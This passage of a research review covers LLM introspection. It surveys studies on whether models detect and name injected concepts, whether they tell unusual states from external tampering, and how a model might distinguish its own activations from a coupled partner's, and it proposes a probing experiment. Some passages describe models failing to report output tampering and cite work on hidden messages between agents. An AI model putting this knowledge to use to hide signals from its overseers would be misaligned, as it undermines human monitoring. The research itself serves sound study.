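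These successes don't imply that models can generally report their internal states. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection (2026)* compared eight open models with several controls and found that the models' reporting was far below a useful level. *All Quiet on the Neural Front (2026)* found that models did not report injected pain states.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

A receiver that noticed an external signal would still have to identify which part of its state was external. The table shows that detection and correct naming often do not occur together.

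| Model and study | Claimed to detect a thought | Also named it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B with a grey image (Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues) | 44.7% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with a grey image (Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues) | 61.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B without its refusal direction (Macar and colleagues) | 63.8% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, best layer for each measure (Lederman and Mahowald) | 53.9% | 13.9% |
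| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer for each measure (Lederman and Mahowald) | 31.7% | 12.9% |

Lederman and Mahowald argue that Qwen3-235B and Llama detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. If a model had partial access to the concept, its wrong guesses should be related to that concept, but they tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. When Qwen3-235B named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer.

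The researchers could also change one ability more than the other. In the original conversation, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok". When they replaced "Ok" with the concept they were about to inject, correct naming improved more than detection at every layer. When they stopped the injection before the model began to reply, correct naming fell sharply. This suggests that a model often finds the right word only because the vector keeps pushing it towards that word.

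The results of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues seem to conflict with this account. After removing the vector, they gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts in random order and asked which one they had injected. They then measured, in bits, how much the answers revealed about the injected concept. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, and reading the answer from a late layer gave up to 1.66. The readout was almost always right for "programming" and never right for "cats" or "bread".

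The concept had therefore survived in the cache, and a push towards the word itself can't explain why the model chose the right number. But the information was greatest under a prompt where the model detected injections no better than chance. Lederman and Mahowald argue that such a readout shows only that the concept still affects the model, not that the model has recognised an injection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

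Some injected concepts are much easier for a model to detect than others. Macar and colleagues found detection rates of 97% for "trees" and 0% for "monuments". Zou, Sun and colleagues traced part of this variation to how well each concept vector matched what the relevant attention heads read. A vector's content can therefore affect whether the model detects it, even if the resulting signal doesn't identify that content.

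### Does the report pass through the changed state?

An intervention can put a model in some state and also cause it to report that state accurately, without the report depending on the state. Suppose researchers train a model to take risks, and it then describes itself as a risk-taker. It may have examined its own tendencies, or the training may have taught it both to take risks and to describe itself that way. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) call the second case causal bypassing.

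They regard detecting injected thoughts as the best existing test against this. A vector for bread has no direct connection to the idea of an injection, so something in the model has to turn the unusual state into a report of one. Naming the concept is weaker evidence, because the vector can produce the word "bread" directly. Lindsey's requirement that the report of an injection come first therefore protects the detection result, but not the naming.

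The location test is further evidence, because a vector for bread has no direct connection to the label "6" either. When Zou, Sun and colleagues made the later attention heads attend to a different token, the location the model reported tended to change accordingly. The gate features that Macar and colleagues studied causally link the changed state to the answer.

A report can depend on an internal state without the model monitoring that state. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives the example of a rule that reports an alteration whenever an activation exceeds a certain size. The report would be accurate and would depend on the activation, but the rule would not represent where the activation came from.

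### Unusual or external?

In Lindsey's test, "my state is unusual" and "someone changed my activations" are true in the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims with a prompt that made the model's state unusual without any injection. The prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. They then asked the model about injected thoughts as before.

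Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed the original test, often reported an injected thought after this prompt. The only other answer they could give was that nothing was unusual, so the researchers also let them choose among three answers, which were a manipulated prompt, changed activations and no intervention. Llama did little better than chance and tended to choose changed activations. Qwen mostly chose no intervention, and Gemma-3-27B also failed to tell the three cases apart.

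Zou, Sun and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be introspection if the report depends on an internal change and isn't a direct translation of it. They also found that typing the concept words into the prompt did not reproduce the effect of injecting the concepts. The disagreement is mainly about what should count as introspection. To distinguish self from other, a model has to identify where a signal came from, and Singh and colleagues found no evidence that these models could, though they expect that training could teach it.

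The same gap appears when researchers tamper with words. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark (2026)*, changing a model's output as it wrote raised its surprise in all 19 models, but almost none reported tampering. When a model did mention the anomaly, it attributed it to something innocent, such as a typo. Xu's receivers reported an inserted memory almost as often when it was a copy of their own as when it was their partner's.

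A detector of unusual states can appear to detect external ones. Suppose 2% of a model's own states are unusual, compared with 60% of states that contain an injected vector. If states from the two sources are equally common, the probability that an unusual state is external is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.02), or 97%. If the external states come instead from a partner whose signals also produce unusual states 2% of the time, the probability falls to 50%, and detecting an unusual state doesn't help identify its source.

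Injected vectors are easy to notice partly because researchers choose layers and strengths that work. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that Gemma usually missed a vector with 10% of the activation's length. Strong vectors can be missed too. When Lindsey used random vectors, Opus 4.1 needed about four times the usual strength to notice any, and then did so in only 9 of 100 trials. A receiver could therefore miss a partner's signal that is weak or lies along directions to which the receiver is insensitive, even if the signal changed its answer.

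Whether a coupled model's signals would look normal to the receiver depends on how they arrive. The Bicameral Model trains its translators to produce states that the receiver can use, but this training doesn't require the states to look ordinary, so the unchanged language model might react to them as anomalies. An exact copy's states can look like the receiver's own. They would stand out only if they didn't fit the current text, for example if they concerned a calculator while the receiver was writing about a garden. If both copies were working on the same problem, the states could fit the text too well to be noticed.

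## What experiment would show a self-other distinction in a shared layer?

Two studies from 2026 each carried out part of such an experiment. Xu passed one model's activations to another and tested whether the receiver confused the two sources, but did not train the models or probe their internal states. Li and colleagues probed and edited a source signal, but in single models, where the sources were roles in a chat. Nobody appears to have combined the two approaches. The experiment proposed below would do so with published methods.

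*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that recent audits treat the presence of a message, its content and its sender's identity as separate properties of a channel. The proposed test keeps presence and content the same and changes only which model processed the message.

### Two models and one note

The experiment uses two copies of a small language model, A and B. Both read the same card, which describes four delivery plans and tells the reader to choose the cheapest one unless a note they read themselves sets another priority. One model then reads a note, such as "The priority is fastest delivery", while the other reads an unrelated filler sentence of the same length. Each model then chooses a plan. If A read the note about fastest delivery, A should choose the fastest plan and B the cheapest.

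While the models read these sentences, software averages their residual streams at a middle layer, and both continue from the result:

s = (a + b)/2

This is the Bicameral Model's formula with no translator and the gate fixed at ½, except that both models merge at the same layer and time. The coupling is off for the rest of the run.

Before training, s is the same whichever copy reads the note. If the note produces (2, 1) and the filler produces (1, 3), their average, s, is (1.5, 2) either way. Neither copy can then distinguish which of them read the note, so any later ability to do so must come from training.

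Training adjusts only small adapters before and after the merge, with separate adapters for A and B. The training rewards each model for choosing the right plan. If the adapters are like those Flamant and colleagues used, which have no effect until trained, the untrained pair is an exact baseline. The reward depends on which model read the note, but nothing labels an activation as own or external.

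To solve this task, the adapters would have to mark the note itself, for example by writing A's priorities along different directions from B's. A constant marker for each model would not be enough, because both models contribute to s in every trial. Both markers would always be present, so they would not show which model read the note.

The task must also require the models to use each other's signals. Some notes therefore contain a fact, such as a surcharge on one plan, that both models should take into account regardless of which one read it. A model that ignored its partner would get these trials wrong. Xu ran a similar check by giving the two cards different surcharges. Moving the partner's cache in front of Qwen's own reduced how often Qwen claimed the partner's priority by 46 percentage points, but reduced how often it used the partner's surcharge by only 8 points. This suggests that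 the move did not simply weaken everything in the partner's cache.

A could still take a shortcut by attending to its own earlier text to detect whether it contains a note. An attention mask prevents this by stopping later tokens from attending to the note or the filler in the layers below the merge, so anything A uses from the note has to come through s.

### Reading the source from the state

The researcher records s and the states in later layers, then trains a linear probe to predict which model read the note. Every note appears in both conditions, so the probe can't identify the reader from the note's content. In the later layers, where the two models' states can differ, a single probe should also classify the note as "own" or "external" for both readers.

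The probe has to work on notes it was not trained on. Li and colleagues fitted their directions on 75 texts and tested them on 75 others with different wording. Here, the test notes should also contain new priorities, because the network could learn unrelated directions for "A read about speed" and "A read about reliability". If a probe trained on priority notes fails on notes about facts, it may be detecting that A read a priority rather than a general source signal.

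Probes can also memorise their training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. The table compares the probe's accuracy on this control task with its accuracy at identifying parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs.

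| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have got much of its score by memorising. Hewitt and Liang use the term selectivity for the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on a control task with random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes.

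Selectivity can mislead too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that other tests had ranked as the most selective scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. If a state makes words easy to identify, it also makes their random labels easier to learn, so the control score doesn't depend on the probe alone. The untrained pair is a stricter baseline here because its merged states are the same for both sources, so no probe can do better than 50%.

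The researcher should also shuffle the source labels and retrain the probe. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) did this ten times and averaged the results. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels only among states at the same position to rule out position as a cue, and the same restriction would work here.

### Changing only the source

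To test whether the models use the signal, the researcher pairs each run in which A reads a note with one in which B reads the same note. The researcher then finds the few directions along which the two merged states differ most and copies the values along those directions from the second run into the first, leaving the rest of the state unchanged.

If the models use these directions to tell which of them read the note, A should now follow the note less often and B more often. Both models read s, so one edit tests both.

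The researcher should repeat the edit with random directions. When Li and colleagues did this, random directions changed the rate at which models claimed a message by at most 0.15, while removing the source signal along the fitted directions changed it by at least 0.17. Because these two figures are close, the researcher should make the comparison separately for each trained pair.

An edit can also change behaviour in a way the network never does on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* reports such a case in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, on a task of predicting which of two names comes next. Replacing all the activations in one feedforward block shifted the model's preference between the names by 8% in the wrong direction. Replacing them along a single learned direction shifted it by 46.7% in the right direction. When the researchers removed the part of that learned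 direction that could not affect later layers, the effect fell to 13.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov et al. trained and evaluated their directions.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) supports the view that training matters. It studies why copying part of a state can change a model's output more than copying all of it. Suppose the output is the sum of two entries of a state, and the source changes only the first entry, by 1. Copying the whole state changes the output by 1. Copying only along the direction with the largest effect changes it by 1.21, because this also moves the second entry, which the source did not affect.

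Distributed alignment search, the method described earlier for learning such directions, often has this problem. On one benchmark, its median score was two to three times that of copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of the excess to a training objective that rewards larger effects. When they trained the method to match a target effect instead, most of the excess disappeared.

In the proposed test, the edit's effect should match the difference between the two unedited runs. That difference is the full effect of changing the source, because s is the only route from the note to the answer, and replacing the whole merged state at the note's positions therefore has the same effect as letting B read the note instead of A. An edit with a larger effect has added something besides the change of source. Fitting the directions to differences between states, as Li and colleagues did,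 avoids rewarding large effects, but the researcher should still make the comparison. Li and colleagues' edits closed 90–130% of the corresponding gap when they removed the source signal from a model's own message, and 9–126% when they added it to a user's message.

### Three hypotheses and their predictions

The table shows what each hypothesis predicts when A reads the note and the researcher then edits the state to look as if B had read it. The numbers are invented for illustration.

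| Hypothesis | Probe accuracy on new notes | A follows the note, before → after the edit | B follows the note, before → after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source signal | 50% | 50% → 50% | 50% → 50% |
| A readable signal that neither model uses | 95% | 50% → 50% | 50% → 50% |
| A signal that each model uses relative to itself | 95% | 90% → 15% | 10% → 85% |

The first hypothesis is wrong if the probe beats its controls on new notes. It is also wrong if A follows the same notes more often when A read them than when B did, because that difference can only have come through s. A probe accuracy of 50% would not confirm the hypothesis, because a linear probe can miss a nonlinear signal.

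A difference in behaviour would also refute the second hypothesis, because it would show that the models use some source signal. If the edit then has no effect, the models use a different signal from the one the researcher found.

The third hypothesis fails if each model follows a note equally often regardless of which model read it. It also fails if the edit changes both models' rates in the same direction. For example, if both rates fell from 90% to 15%, A and B would both be relying on a fixed label for notes that A had read.

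The researcher then swaps the roles so that B reads the note. The predictions for A and B should swap too. If they don't, the result may only show that one model follows notes more readily than the other. Xu used 600 episodes per model, which kept the 95% margin of error for the main percentages within about 4 points, small enough to detect differences as large as those in the table.

Even if A and B show opposite effects, A might have learned either to recognise its own signals and treat everything else as external, or only to recognise B's. To find out which, the researcher could replace B with models from other trained pairs. A should disregard the new partners' priority notes without further training if it recognises its own signals, but may follow them if it has only learned to reject B's.

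### Other explanations for a positive result

A probe or a model could use several cues that have little to do with a learned source signal.

| Possible cue | Control |
|---|---|
| Signal size | Scale a and b to the same length before averaging them |
| Position | Put the note and the filler at the same positions |
| Style | Use the same notes, word for word, for both sources |
| Gate value | Fix the gate at ½ |
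| Traces left by a translator | Use copies of one model, which need no translator |
| Content | Show every note with both sources, and test the probe on new notes |

Some of these controls could remove a real cue to a signal's source. In the MixMo experiments, an image's share of a mixture helped the network assign it to the right output, and a coupled model might likewise learn to make its own signals larger. The researcher should therefore run the test with and without scaling the signals to equal length. If the distinction disappears with scaling, it depended on signal size.

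A later version could use learned gates and translators, as most coupled systems do. A probe given only the gate value would then show how much the gate reveals. The researcher could also pass each model's own state through a translator, as in the bypassed version of the Bicameral Model, so that its own signals and external ones carry similar traces.

Three more comparisons would help identify the cause of a positive result:

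- **Untrained coupling.** The gate has to stay at ½ here too. In the training runs that Flamant and colleagues followed over time, the gates started near zero, so an untrained pair of that kind would hardly be coupled at all.
- **Coupling switched off.** A's choices should be the same whatever B reads. If they are not, information is leaking between the models by another route.
- **Training without ownership.** A second pair learns to follow every note, whoever read it. Its separate adapters may still drift apart and leave traces that a probe can detect. If its source signal is as strong as the first pair's, the reward for telling sources apart did not produce that signal.

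### When the distinction appears

Repeating the test at checkpoints during training would show whether a source signal appears before the models use it. The checkpoints need to be close together, and one every 2,000 examples would capture changes as fast as those Flamant and colleagues saw when they trained coupled models on multiplication. The primary began to influence the auxiliary within 4,000 examples, and correct calculator calls became more common after that. Accuracy stayed at 0% for 28,000 examples, then rose to 40–60% within another 4,000 to 8,000.

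If the probe succeeds several checkpoints before A and B begin to treat notes differently, the signal was readable before it affected their choices. The edit should start to work only when that difference in behaviour appears. The researcher would need to train several pairs, because results can vary widely between runs, as they did for the Bicameral Model with adapters.

Checkpoints could also help explain why some ordinary models mark their own messages. Li and colleagues found this mark in Qwen3.8-27B but not in Qwen3.5-27B or Qwen3.6-27B, which have the same architecture. They suggest that the mark develops when training rewards a model for telling inside from outside, as reinforcement learning for agents may do. They propose comparing checkpoints from before and after such training. The coupled pair would test a similar idea for activations that another model computed.

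### What the test cannot settle

A positive result would show that training can produce a self-other distinction in a shared layer when the task rewards it, but not that existing coupled systems have one, since most of their tasks don't depend on which network computed a signal. A negative result would not rule the distinction out, because larger adapters, a larger model or longer training might still produce it.

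The result may also depend on how the model receives the activations. When Xu added a vector for the partner's priority to Qwen's activations, Qwen never gave that priority as its own. It often did so when it read the partner's cache, but closing the link to the cache before the questions removed almost all of these false claims. A finding about averaged residual streams might therefore not apply to shared caches.

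The test would fail if B were an exact copy of A, with the same adapters as well as the same original weights, because s would again be the same whichever model read the note. A model that passed would therefore be recognising marks left by its adapters, which another model could reproduce. Xu's receivers had a similar problem with copies. In their reports of an inserted memory, a partner's cache scored higher than a copy of their own in only 52–57% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

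The test also avoids feedback by merging the models only while they read one sentence. In a system that stays coupled, a state's origin becomes a matter of degree (see the section on tracing). A researcher could train a probe to predict each component's share of a state, but would first have to choose a rule for calculating that share. A network that tracked which component last sent a signal could fail a test based on which component first produced it.
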